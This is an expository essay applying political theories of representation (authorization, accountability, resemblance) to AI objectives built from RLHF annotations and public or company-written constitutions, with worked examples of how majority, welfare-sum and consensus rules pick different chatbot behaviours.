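# Authorization, accountability and likeness as tests of AI objectives that claim to represent people

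## What it means to say that an AI objective represents people

An AI system's objective is the target that its developers train or instruct it to pursue. It may be a learned score that rates the system's outputs, or a written set of principles. Developers often build it from the preferences, judgments or interests of many people, which makes it an aggregate objective. They often describe the result as if those people supported it. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026) observes in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that AI laboratories claim to align their systems with "human values" but leave the phrase underspecified.

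Political theorists have worked out in some detail what it means to claim that a politician represents people. A member of parliament might represent her voters because they elected her, because they can remove her from office, because she resembles them, or because she looks after their interests, and she might meet any one of these conditions without the others. The same tests can apply to an AI objective. The represented are the people it supposedly stands for, and whether the claim is true depends on how the objective came about and which test one applies.

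### How many people's input becomes one objective

The most common approach uses comparisons. A developer pays or recruits annotators, shows them a prompt and several of a language model's responses, and asks which response is better, perhaps by a named criterion such as harmfulness. If several annotators judge the same item, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a single score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives these four steps as the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method of this kind. Some related methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model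 and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

The usual way to fit a reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two responses, the formula predicts how likely a randomly drawn annotator is to prefer y:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

When the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If y leads by one point, it predicts that 73 percent will prefer y, and if y leads by two points, 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. During the final training step, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version. If the developer sets that penalty low, a small difference in score can shift much of the probability from one response to another. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a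 survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow during this step.

Nothing in the procedure requires annotators to agree. If they disagree because one of them misread the prompt, averaging is a sensible way to remove the noise. If they disagree because they want different things, one number per response still has to come out, and the fit settles their dispute whether or not anybody intended it to. (There is also a prior doubt, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises, about whether annotators' responses are preferences at all.)

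The other route uses a written document. In Constitutional AI, a technique from the company Anthropic, a language model judges responses against written principles, in place of the annotators. Normally the company chooses the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked the public instead. They recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that training could not implement, which left 275 statements. The team turned the best-supported ones into a constitution and trained a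 model on it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a looser connection between the public and a model's written rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of prompts chosen by OpenAI. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher or another model drafted changes to the rules. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of these changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It lists as a limitation that it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

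A developer can also write such a document without public input on this scale. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, told a panel that Anthropic has been open that the text is not a constitution "flowing from the governed", according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). The constitution is an objective, but consulting a dozen or so reviewers falls far short of combining the views of a public.

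### When annotators count as representatives

An objective can rest on many people's input without representing them. In the 2022 InstructGPT project, OpenAI trained a language model to follow instructions. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened prospective annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own judgments, with 75 percent as a soft cut-off. Coyne calls this role extension. The annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and a designer who thinks an annotator judged a case wrongly has no reason to let that judgment stand.

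Coyne describes two roles for annotators besides extension. They may supply evidence, either about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about what a community thinks (would most people find this offensive?). Or they may have authority, acting as a sort of "mini-legislature" for the wider population, in which case their answers bind the designers because of who the annotators are. In his view, authority requires at least a random or representative selection of annotators and the designers' consent to be bound by them, both of which ordinary annotation work lacks.

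A claim to represent a population fits the authority role best. In a weaker sense, it also fits the version of the evidence role in which annotators work like a poll, but it does not fit extension. The practical worry is that a company may advertise authority when it is actually practising extension. Responsibility for what the system does would then appear to pass to "the people", while the company keeps nearly all of the control.

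### The rule and the option it selects

Someone who says that an AI objective represents people could mean that those people had a proper say in the procedure, which is the choice of an aggregation rule and of the population whose input it combines. They could also mean that the system's resulting behaviour suits those people. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. In an election, for example, a citizen may accept the electoral law and loathe the winner, or may be well served by an official whose appointment was a scandal.

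Developers usually settle the rule and the population before any input arrives, often for reasons of cost or convenience. *Position* (2026), a paper sceptical of preference aggregation, argues that a system "aligned to aggregate preference" is in practice aligned to whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to sample. Even the careful projects restricted who counts. Huang and colleagues left out people who had never come across generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. These restrictions may well be defensible (the pilots without the screening question produced poor data).

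### Three aggregation rules

Suppose that n people face several options, and write uᵢ(a) for the benefit that person i gets from option a.

A welfare sum adds up the benefits and picks the option with the highest total:

W(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a)

Taking the average instead gives the same winner as long as the population stays fixed. The rule requires a common scale, on which three points of benefit to one person count as much as three points to another.

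A majority vote counts heads. Let N(a, b) be the number of people for whom uᵢ(a) is greater than uᵢ(b). Then:

a beats b if N(a, b) > N(b, a)

The rule picks the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. It ignores how strong preferences are, so somebody who slightly prefers a to b cancels out somebody who strongly prefers b to a. With three or more options there may be no winner, because one majority can prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a. The rule then needs a supplement to choose an option.

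A stakeholder consensus picks only what everyone at the table can accept. Let tᵢ be the smallest benefit that person i will put up with. The acceptable options are:

K = { a : uᵢ(a) ≥ tᵢ for every person i }

A single refusal removes an option from K. If K contains several options, a further choice is needed, and if it contains none, the group gets whatever happens when it fails to agree.

A small example shows how much the results of these rules can differ. One hundred people must decide which of three behaviours, A, B or C, a chatbot should adopt for a contested kind of request. They fall into three groups, and everyone in a group gets the same benefit from a given behaviour, measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

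| | People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 55 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Group Y | 30 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Group Z | 15 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Total benefit | 100 | 475 | 645 | 515 |
| Lowest individual benefit | | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A wins the majority vote. It beats C by 55 to 45, and it beats B by 70 to 30 because group Z also prefers A to B, though by only one point. B has the highest welfare sum, with 645 points against 475 for A and 515 for C, and nearly half of its total comes from the 30 people in group Y. If everybody refuses any behaviour that gives them fewer than 5 points, only C is left, and it wins by consensus. A developer could therefore present any of the three behaviours as theirs, although the 100 people and their benefits are the same in each case.

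The consensus result depends on the threshold. If everyone had required at least 6, no option would have passed, and if everyone had accepted 2, A would have passed along with C. The population matters as much. Suppose the developer had recruited 30 people from group X, 55 from Y and 15 from Z. A majority vote would then pick B, by 55 to 45 over A and by 85 to 15 over C, even though each group's preferences are unchanged.

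### The rules that developers actually apply

A standard reward model follows none of these three rules exactly. According to a theorem set out by Halpern and colleagues, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score in the idealized case where comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. In the example, if the alternatives appear equally often, A scores 0.625 (the average of 70 and 55 percent), B scores 0.575 and C scores 0.30. A comes first, as it does under majority vote.

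This ranking depends on which responses the developer compares. Suppose the language model produces C twice, in slightly different words. A's score falls to 0.60, because it is now compared with C more often and beats it only narrowly. B's score rises to 0.67, because it beats C by 85 to 15. B now ranks above A, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues treat this sensitivity to near-copies as a serious problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases.

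Many developers instead keep only the majority verdict from each comparison before fitting the reward model. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. Under this rule, A ranks first with or without the extra copy of C. So a seemingly clerical choice about how to store the labels can determine which behaviour the chatbot learns.

The public constitution of Huang and colleagues came out of a rule closer to consensus. Their software sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and it found two. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

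GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Because the rule multiplies the groups' levels of support, a statement that nobody in one group supports scores zero, however popular it is in the other. This protects a minority from a large majority, provided that the minority shows up as a group in the voting data. But the rule does not require unanimity. The lowest score admitted to the constitution was 0.723, so a statement could enter even if more than a quarter of one group withheld agreement, as long as everyone in the other agreed. The team chose this cut-off, rather than deriving it from a theory of consent, so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one, which made the two trained models easier to compare.

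### Pitkin's views of representation

The standard account of what "represent" can mean comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which analyses the concept through the uses of the word. Her shortest definition of "represent" is "make present again", and she distinguishes four views of what that involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the question each view addresses and the standard it implies. All four views were developed for human representatives, and it is disputed whether a formula can be a representative, partly because acting for people differs from portraying them, a distinction that *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* draws.

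The formalistic view concerns the institutional arrangements around a representative, which are authorization and accountability. Authorization is the process, such as an election, through which the represented give someone standing to speak or act for them. Accountability comes afterwards and covers the representative's duty to explain its conduct and the power of the represented to sanction or replace it. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes these as giving an account and punishing wrongdoing. Under the formalistic view, one can ask whether a representative holds the position legitimately and can be removed by the represented. The view sets no standard for conduct in office, so an official whom the voters properly elected, and can properly dismiss, represents them in this sense even while governing badly.

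In descriptive representation, a representative stands for people by resembling them in looks, interests, experiences or opinions, and is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. One way to seek this likeness is to recruit a sample of annotators that mirrors the population by age and income. Another is to train a reward model whose scores reproduce the proportions in which people prefer one answer to another.

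A symbolic representative also stands for people, but through what the representative means to them, as a monarch may stand for a nation. Symbolic representation is judged by the response the representative evokes, specifically how far the people represented accept the representative.

Substantive representation means acting for people, which requires advancing their interests while staying responsive to their wishes. The standard is whether the outcomes the representative promotes serve the people represented, and theorists disagree about how to tell. Some go by the preferences people express, and others by an objective account of what is good for them. The 100-person example doesn't specify which of these its benefit numbers measure, so a 7 could be how much someone wants behaviour A or how much good it would do them.

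Pitkin never fully explains how the four views fit together. She does suggest that some disputes about representatives persist because people judge a claim made under one view by the standard of another. The 100-person example can produce such a dispute. Suppose everyone had agreed in advance to decide by majority. A defender of behaviour A could point to that agreement, and a critic could point to the 45 people who get 2 points out of 10. Both would be right about the facts, but the defender would be talking about authorization and the critic about acting for people.

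## The view that representatives must be authorized and answerable

Suppose that the 100 people in the earlier example had never agreed to decide by majority. Three companies each apply a different one of the three aggregation rules, get three different behaviours, and announce that their own chatbot speaks for all 100. All three have calculated correctly, so checking their arithmetic can't show which of them speaks for the group. On the formalistic view, none of them does, because the 100 people never authorized any of the companies and have no means of dismissing one.

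The case for this view starts from the standing people gain by claiming to represent others. When a company says it decided how its chatbot should behave, critics can ask it to defend the decision, but when it says the public decided, critics seem to be arguing with the public. If anyone could gain this standing by studying people closely enough, whoever had the best data about a population would have the best claim to speak for it, and the population could not refuse. Authorization lets the people represented choose who speaks for them, and accountability lets them withdraw that choice if their representative stops serving them well.

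The legal scholar Jacob Eisler makes a similar argument about election law in *Alignment, Autonomy, and Democratic Consent*. Some scholars in that field use "alignment" to mean agreement between what a government does and what its people want. Eisler finds this goal attractive but thinks it neglects consent, since a government could match popular preferences while suppressing free speech. He calls a polity whose members are equal, "but not by their own volition", an egalitarian autocracy. His argument concerns state power, so it probably applies more strongly to an AI system that decides benefit claims than to one that helps people write emails.

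### Hobbes's author and actor

Thomas Hobbes gives a classic statement of the authorization view in *Leviathan* (1651). He distinguishes a natural person, whose words and actions count as his own, from an artificial person, whose words and actions represent someone else's. Someone who speaks for another is an "actor", and whoever owns the words is their "author". If a merchant authorizes an agent to sign a contract, the merchant is the author and has to honour it.

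Hobbes also writes that feigned authority "obligeth the actor only, there being no author but himself" (Standard Ebooks edition). Someone who makes an agreement through an actor may demand proof of the actor's authority, and is not bound by the agreement if none appears. If they knew from the start that they would get only the actor's word, the agreement stands, but the actor becomes its author.

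This view puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to speak for others. If a company says its model expresses the public's values but can't show that the public authorized it, the company is responsible for what the model does and can't pass that responsibility to the public. It may still be entitled to sell the model, and the model may still be good.

Hobbes adds that inanimate things cannot be authors. An overseer can act on behalf of a bridge, but the bridge cannot authorize him, so his authority has to come from somebody else. A file of recorded preferences cannot authorize anyone either. The people who supplied the preferences could authorize a developer to act on them, but the developer's possession of the file is no evidence that they did.

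Hobbes's account lets the representative do too much once authorized. He holds that every subject is the author of whatever the sovereign does. In a passage that the study guide LitCharts quotes, he concludes that a subject who punishes the sovereign is punishing another for the subject's own actions. Authorization of this kind rules out accountability, so a company that obtained it once could do as it liked with its model. Defenders of the formalistic view therefore usually want both authorization and accountability.

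### What could authorize an AI objective

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more flexible condition. People may authorize a particular representative or the rules for selecting one. They can do either by endorsement, or by having the power to reject and not using it. For example, a club member who could have forced a vote against the secretary but did not has authorized the secretary.

To authorize an AI objective, people could approve the finished reward model or constitution, or they could approve the aggregation rule and the population whose input it combines. Their silence could count as approval of either, but only if they had the power to reject it.

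Users who accept a company's terms of service when they open an account agree to conditions for using the product, but they do not choose its objective. Declining the terms does not let them reject the objective either, since they only lose access and it stays in force for everyone else. The terms also leave out people who are affected by the system but have no account, such as a job applicant whose application an employer screens with it.

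A developer might argue that its objective has everyone's hypothetical consent because people would have agreed to it if asked under fair conditions, such as before they knew which group they belonged to. In the 100-person example, someone in this position has a 55 percent chance of being in group X, 30 percent of being in Y and 15 percent of being in Z. The expected benefit is 4.75 points from A, 6.45 from B and 5.15 from C. Someone who wants the highest expected benefit would agree to B, but a cautious person who wants to avoid the worst outcome would agree to C, under which nobody gets fewer than 5 points.

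Whether people would consent to an objective depends on how cautious the developer assumes they are. An argument from hypothetical consent may give a good reason to think the objective fair. But the people it describes exercise no power through it, and a person's actual refusal doesn't refute it. For a formalist, that is enough to show that hypothetical consent isn't a form of authorization.

A legislature has a better claim to represent citizens because they elect it under rules they can change. It could enact an aggregation rule or require developers to train on a particular document. But its mandate has to cover the AI's objective. A law that only permits a company to sell chatbots does not authorize the company to speak for citizens. The mandate also does not extend to people outside the jurisdiction, who may use the same model, or to residents who cannot vote.

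The most direct method is a ratifying vote on the finished text. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes one as the last stage of a process that begins with public education, followed by hearings and online consultations where people raise ideas and concerns. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives would then draft the text, with some protection from publicity so that they could bargain candidly. The draft would go back to the public for debate and ratification, by referendum or through an elected body. Every AI model in the jurisdiction above a certain size or capability, including private models, would have to be trained on the ratified text.

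Existing projects have not gone this far. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, participants voted only on separate statements. A ratifying vote would let people reject the whole document, but it would still exclude children and foreigners and bind the citizens who voted against it. Abiri presents the proposal as a thought experiment, partly because it assumes that training on written principles works as well as developers claim.

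A vote also needs a rule of its own, and the choice of that rule can decide the outcome. Suppose the 100 people vote on which aggregation rule to use, and each knows what behaviour it would produce. The 55 people in group X do best under a majority vote, the 30 in group Y under a welfare sum, and the 15 in group Z under a stakeholder consensus. If a majority is enough to ratify, group X ratifies majority voting. If ratification needs everyone's agreement, and everyone still insists on at least 5 points, only the consensus rule passes. At some point the group has to rely on a procedure that it did not choose by an earlier procedure. Existing democracies have the same problem, but their citizens at least have an inherited procedure that most of them recognize, and the users of a chatbot do not. (A randomly selected panel is another possible source of authority, though its claim rests largely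 on likeness.)

### Abiri's case for public authorship

Abiri sees Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" as an attempt to borrow trust from established political institutions by imitating their forms. He quotes the company's acknowledgement, about an earlier version of the document, that the selection of principles "reflects our own choices as designers". He thinks such a text can still do some good, since people can read it and criticize the model by its standards. But in his view it lacks the connection to a self-governing community that gives a political constitution its authority.

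In a later paper, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) develops the point using social media as a precedent. Platforms made it much easier for people to publish and organize, but they still faced a crisis of legitimacy because the public questioned why a few firms should decide who gets heard. Meta responded by setting up the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions and gives written reasons. Abiri grants that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary. They help justify how a company moderates speech, but they don't establish why it should have that power at all.

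His remedy is for governments to have important AI rules made by institutions that the public already treats as authoritative, ensure that the public gets rules and reasons in a form it can follow, and guarantee an impartial review when people challenge a decision. Where a full explanation of an output is impossible, he would accept stable published principles, short letters of reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to contest them.

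This argument does not by itself establish the formalistic view, however, because Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the governed that someone holds power rightfully. A company might produce that belief with a good publicity campaign, and a public might withhold it from a properly authorized body. His evidence about platforms supports the prediction that useful AI systems will meet resistance if people do not recognize the authority behind them. The conclusion that the companies have no right to speak for the public also requires the premise that only people's own authorization could confer that right.

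### Why predicting a vote does not replace it

If a reward model predicted people's preferences well enough, a developer might ask why it needs their authorization when it already knows what they would say. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) examines several projects that attempt this kind of prediction. In one, GPT-4 predicted participants' opinions of statements they had not seen, and helped to write statements that more of them would support. Afterwards, 84 percent said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. Another team used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to stand in for individual voters.

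The two philosophers doubt that such proxies are reliable yet, but they assume for argument's sake that the proxies work well. Someone still has to combine the proxies' answers by some decision rule, and some people will lose. After a majority vote, the losers can see the count and understand why they lost. If a language model writes the winning statement, they can't reproduce or inspect how the model got from their opinions to the result, and they can't rule out that it is biased or that someone manipulated it. Lazar and Manuali conclude that procedures for settling conflicts between interests must be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and that language models do not meet these conditions.

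They also object that a proxy treats a person's opinions as fixed. People sometimes change their minds when they argue with opponents, and a proxy built from an initial survey misses these changes. Repeating the survey would help keep the proxy up to date, but the person still would not have taken part in the argument. On their account, equal control over decisions is also part of what makes officials accountable and gives them authority to act on others' behalf. A voter has that control even if she votes as everyone expected, because she could have voted differently, but a perfect forecast of her vote does not give her any such control.

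This argument applies only partly to a standard reward model. Anyone with the data can check the rule a developer uses to combine annotators' choices, but the network that extends those choices to new responses is hard to inspect. Lazar and Manuali also think that equality and authorization matter much more for the state's coercive power than for a chatbot's conversational norms, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. So a company can accept their argument and still use predicted preferences to make its chatbot more agreeable, but it would have trouble defending a claim that accurate predictions gave it the authority to settle a political dispute.

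### Whose agent the system is

Authorization and accountability are both relations between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The goal of aligning AI with "human values" does not specify the principal. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that every judgement of alignment is relative to some principal, so the same system can serve one group well and another badly. He divides the possible principals into "shareholders", defined broadly to include companies, developers, regulators and end users, and "stakeholders", whom the system affects directly or indirectly. The groups overlap, but he expects the most serious failures where they do not.

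His example is predictive policing. The purported aim is to reduce crime, but developers train the system on arrest records, which reflect where the police have been more than where crime occurs. The system then sends more officers to heavily policed neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The residents are stakeholders without the powers of a principal, because they bear the consequences but have the least opportunity to correct the system.

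LaCroix doubts that developers would get a usable target by making everyone a principal. As the number of people grows, the set of specific preferences they all share shrinks towards nothing, and the values that remain, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to train on. Somebody then has to decide whose preferences prevail, so he concludes that alignment is mainly a question of governance. His paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often the interests of these groups conflict. But it shows why a developer can't establish that a system represents "people" by showing that it reliably follows instructions, since those instructions may be the developer's own.

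An AI system is probably the agent of whoever can revise its objective. OpenAI kept the final say over its Model Spec when it sought public input in 2025, and Anthropic kept it over its January 2026 constitution. Neither process ended in a vote that could have stopped the company. Contributors could give advice but could not remove decision-makers who ignored it.

### Sanctions, selection and giving an account

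People usually assume that accountability requires a threat. In what Jane Mansbridge calls the sanctions model, a representative's interests conflict with those of the people she represents, so they have to monitor her, reward good conduct and punish bad. Mansbridge's alternative is the selection model, in which people look for a representative who already has her own reasons to do what they want. They put more effort into choosing well and less into supervising her afterwards. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge 2008) explains that this is efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly.

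A general-purpose chatbot closely fits that description. It receives requests that nobody anticipated, too many for anyone to review, and punishing it after a bad answer makes little sense. So developers try to give a model suitable dispositions before they release it, which resembles selection. But the developer does the selecting. For the public to be the principal, it would have to select either the model or the developer, and it currently selects neither.

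One could apply the selection model to the company instead. A company has some reason to please the public, since people will not pay for a chatbot they dislike. But its interests diverge from the public's when something harmful is profitable or when the people harmed aren't customers. Abiri makes a similar point about platforms, whose concern with profit makes it hard for people to believe that they act in the public interest. The sanctions model was designed for situations where interests diverge in this way.

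Selection changes the form of accountability but does not remove the need for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge distinguishes two ways of giving an account. In narrative accountability, explanations go only from the representative to the represented. Her example is the opinions of the US Supreme Court. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions and explore whether they still want the same things.

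Published principles and reports on changes to them are narrative accounts. They are useful because people can't object to a rule they have never seen. For a deliberative account, the public would need to question somebody who could change the objective in response. That would have to be the developer, because the chatbot can't revise its own training objective, even if it explains its answers honestly.

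All of this assumes that people can tell how their representative is behaving. LaCroix lists three obstacles drawn from economics. People may be unable to observe what an agent does, may not know its characteristics before delegating a task, and may be unable to prove to a third party what happened. All three apply to AI systems whose internal workings even their developers do not fully understand. A right to remove a representative is much less useful to people who can't tell when they should use it.

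### Who can constrain a developer

Elections are only one way to hold power to account. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) identified seven mechanisms that constrain international organizations such as the World Bank, which, like AI companies, are not elected by ordinary people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how each works, and most have a fairly clear counterpart for AI companies.

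| Mechanism | How it works | Who could use it on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors can remove subordinates, limit their discretion or adjust their pay | Executives and the board |
| Supervisory | One organization acts as principal over another | Regulators |
| Fiscal | Funders withhold or restrict money | Investors and lenders |
| Legal | Courts impose penalties | Courts and enforcement agencies |
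| Market | Investors and consumers act through markets | Investors and paying customers |
| Peer | Organizations evaluate their counterparts | Other AI companies |
| Public reputational | An organization fears damage to its reputation | Journalists, researchers and the wider public |

Hierarchical accountability has the most immediate effect on an objective. An employee who drafts a model's principles badly can be fired, and a board may be able to remove the chief executive who approved them. But this accountability is internal to the company. Fiscal accountability extends it to the company's funders, who can demand changes as a condition of further money. These funders may care about the public but have no duty to represent it.

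Market accountability extends to many of the represented, because they can cancel a subscription. Their influence is proportional to what they spend, so a large corporate customer may count for more than thousands of individuals. The company also has to guess whether someone left because of the price, the speed or the chatbot's politics. The residents in LaCroix's policing example have no subscription to cancel, because the customer is the police department.

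Supervisory and legal accountability come closer to what a formalist wants, since in a democracy voters choose the legislators who write the law. The EU's AI Act lets authorities fine developers who breach their duties under it. But a developer could meet all of those duties while training on whatever aggregate objective it preferred. Another limitation is that a user in Nairobi has no electoral influence over the Act, while a European using the same model has some indirect influence.

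Where state laws require audits, it also matters what the auditor checks. Under Abiri's proposal, independent auditors would test models against the constitution that the public had ratified. If a law instead has auditors check whether developers comply with safety plans they wrote themselves, the audit can still uncover dangerous practices. It gives the public better information, but no say over the objective.

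Peer accountability occurs when one AI company tests another's models, or when several companies sign a voluntary accord. Competitors have the expertise to find faults that outsiders would miss, but they also have commercial reasons to exaggerate a rival's faults or to agree on standards that suit them all. If an accord has no legal force, its signatories answer mainly to one another, and the public can do little but complain when a company breaks its promise.

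Complaints do have some effect through public reputational accountability, the only one of the seven mechanisms open to everyone, including people who neither use the system nor vote where its developer is based. As Abiri notes, when social media platforms lost public trust, they risked losing their audience and facing tighter regulation. But this means reputation worked largely through the market and the law, so people with neither money nor votes in the right place depend on others to take up their cause.

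These mechanisms limit developers, and several could force a company to withdraw a harmful model. But only legislation gives the people being represented a collective power to replace an objective because it no longer represents them. The company still decides how to respond when customers leave, investors withhold money or critics embarrass it.

### Pitkin's objection and the formalist's reply

Pitkin objects that even if a public did gain that power, we would still learn very little about representation, because the formalistic view sets no standard for conduct. Suppose the 100 people vote unanimously to authorize a company and can dismiss it once a year. The company then trains its chatbot to do something they all detest. On the formalistic view, the chatbot represents them until the next vote, as fully as one that served them well. The view seems to miss most of what people want from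 a representative.

A formalist can reply that the objection confuses whether somebody is a representative with whether they are a good one. We call some elected politicians bad representatives, which would make no sense if bad conduct ended the representation. The distinction also protects the people being represented, because if good conduct were enough to make someone a representative, whoever defined good conduct could appoint himself. Under the formalistic view, the 100 people judge the company by whatever standard they like when they vote, and no theorist has to supply one.

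This reply leaves some room for limits on a representative's conduct. People cannot give or withdraw consent unless they can speak freely, organize and take part as equals, and Eisler treats rights to these things as preconditions of legitimate elections. A formalist could therefore say that a company loses its authority if it uses its model to hide information that voters need to judge the company. This limit comes from the conditions of authorization rather than from a theory of people's interests.

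But the reply depends on how good the procedure is. Mansbridge warns that sanctions often fail. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way have documented what they call competitive authoritarian regimes, where elections can be regular and largely free of fraud while the people in power abuse public resources and deny their opponents media coverage. A developer that ran its own ratifying vote, wrote the question and supplied most of the information about the model would have similar advantages. The formalist would have to say whether such a vote authorizes anything, which seems hard to do without asking what the voters knew and what alternatives they had.

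## The view that representatives must resemble the represented

On the descriptive view, something represents people by resembling them. Suppose a country of tenant farmers elects a parliament made up entirely of landowners. Even if the election was fair, someone who holds this view would deny that the parliament represents the country, because its members share so little with the people outside. For a chatbot, the relevant resemblance is between its opinions and the public's. A developer that runs its own ratifying vote can influence the result by writing the question, but it would have more trouble faking this resemblance, because anyone with a good survey could check it.

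### Mirabeau's map

The Comte de Mirabeau told the Estates of Provence in 1789 that a representative body is to a nation what a scale map is to its land, and that "the copy must always have the same proportions as the original". Pitkin quotes the speech, and the political scientist Henry Farrell discusses it in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. Later campaigners for proportional representation borrowed Mirabeau's metaphor, though he did not advocate that system himself. Under proportional representation, a party with 30 percent of the votes gets about 30 percent of the seats. If each district elects a single member instead, a party with 30 percent support in every district may win no seats, leaving nearly a third of voters without a member of their party in parliament's debates.

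Most people can't sit in the assembly that decides for them. The argument for resemblance is that if the assembly contains the same opinions as the nation, in the same proportions, it should decide roughly what the whole nation would have decided, so the people outside lose little by being absent. They also don't have to trust anyone's good intentions, because the members only need to follow their own opinions. A developer could make the same argument for using a random sample of the public as annotators.

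Pitkin points out that every map omits something. A sample of people does too, so somebody has to choose which features of the population to copy. A sample that matches the population by age, gender, income and geography, like the one in Collective Constitutional AI, may still contain too few religious people or too many who enjoy online surveys. Drawing people at random avoids that choice, but some will refuse to take part, and they may differ from those who accept.

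### Deputies and proxies

Philip Pettit separates two kinds of representative that the map metaphor tends to blur. Suppose a resident can't attend a meeting about a new road. She could send a deputy, who finds out what she thinks and says it, whatever his own opinion. If she changes her mind, he should change what he says. Pettit calls this responsive representation. Or she could send a proxy, such as a neighbour whose outlook is so close to hers that his conclusions indicate what hers would be. This is indicative representation, and it works even if the neighbour never asks her anything.

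The difference matters when something unexpected comes up. If an engineer reveals that the road will flood, the deputy has to phone for instructions or guess. The proxy reacts, and his reaction is evidence of how the resident would have reacted. That is an advantage for questions nobody foresaw, which a chatbot gets all the time. But the resident can't control her proxy. If she changes her mind for reasons of her own, he will go on giving his own view, which will no longer be evidence of hers.

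RLHF can involve both kinds of representation. If the developer chose annotators because they resemble the public, they are the public's proxies. The reward model tracks the annotators only until training ends, and then extrapolates from their old answers. Testing how well the reward model predicts its annotators therefore doesn't show whether the annotators resemble anyone else.

### When shared experience matters

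A proxy could hold the right opinions without having led a similar life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes four reasons the political theorist Anne Phillips gives for still wanting shared experience or identity. Members of a disadvantaged group gain confidence from seeing someone like them in office. Their presence partly makes up for past injustice, which may have left the group unable to trust anyone else. They raise interests that earlier representatives overlooked. Including them can also increase participation and strengthen the legitimacy of democratic institutions.

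The argument from overlooked interests carries over to AI most easily. An annotator who uses a screen reader may notice that a chatbot's tables are useless to blind people, a problem sighted annotators might never think to check for. The argument from role models hardly carries over, because the public doesn't see the annotators and a reward model has no gender or upbringing.

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, defends descriptive representation only in certain circumstances. She accepts that its main purpose should be to serve people's substantive interests. She thinks it does this best where a group distrusts outsiders or where the group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that people haven't yet worked out what they want. She also sees separate benefits where others have doubted a group's ability to rule, or where past discrimination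 has left its members with little attachment to the political system.

Her argument depends on a distinction between deliberation, in which representatives try to understand a problem, and aggregation, in which they settle a conflict of interests by counting. Left-handed people have something to contribute when a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments. But if the question only requires a vote, a right-handed politician who fears losing left-handed supporters will vote in their interest. Aggregation requires only that each interest have power in proportion to the number of people who hold it, however that is achieved.

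Ordinary annotation looks like pure aggregation, because annotators judge items separately and don't discuss them. Their backgrounds can still matter, because the developer has to know what people's interests are before it can weight them correctly, and few people have settled views on, say, whether a chatbot should imitate a dead relative for someone who is grieving. On Mansbridge's account, shared experience helps when interests are uncrystallized in this way. It would probably help most if the annotators could talk to one another.

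Mansbridge agrees that, in theory, a single member of each group is enough to bring its perspective into a discussion. In practice, she thinks, several members produce better ideas together, find it easier to voice an unpopular position, and can spread out across the committees that decide the details. Most importantly, they can show that people in the group disagree with one another.

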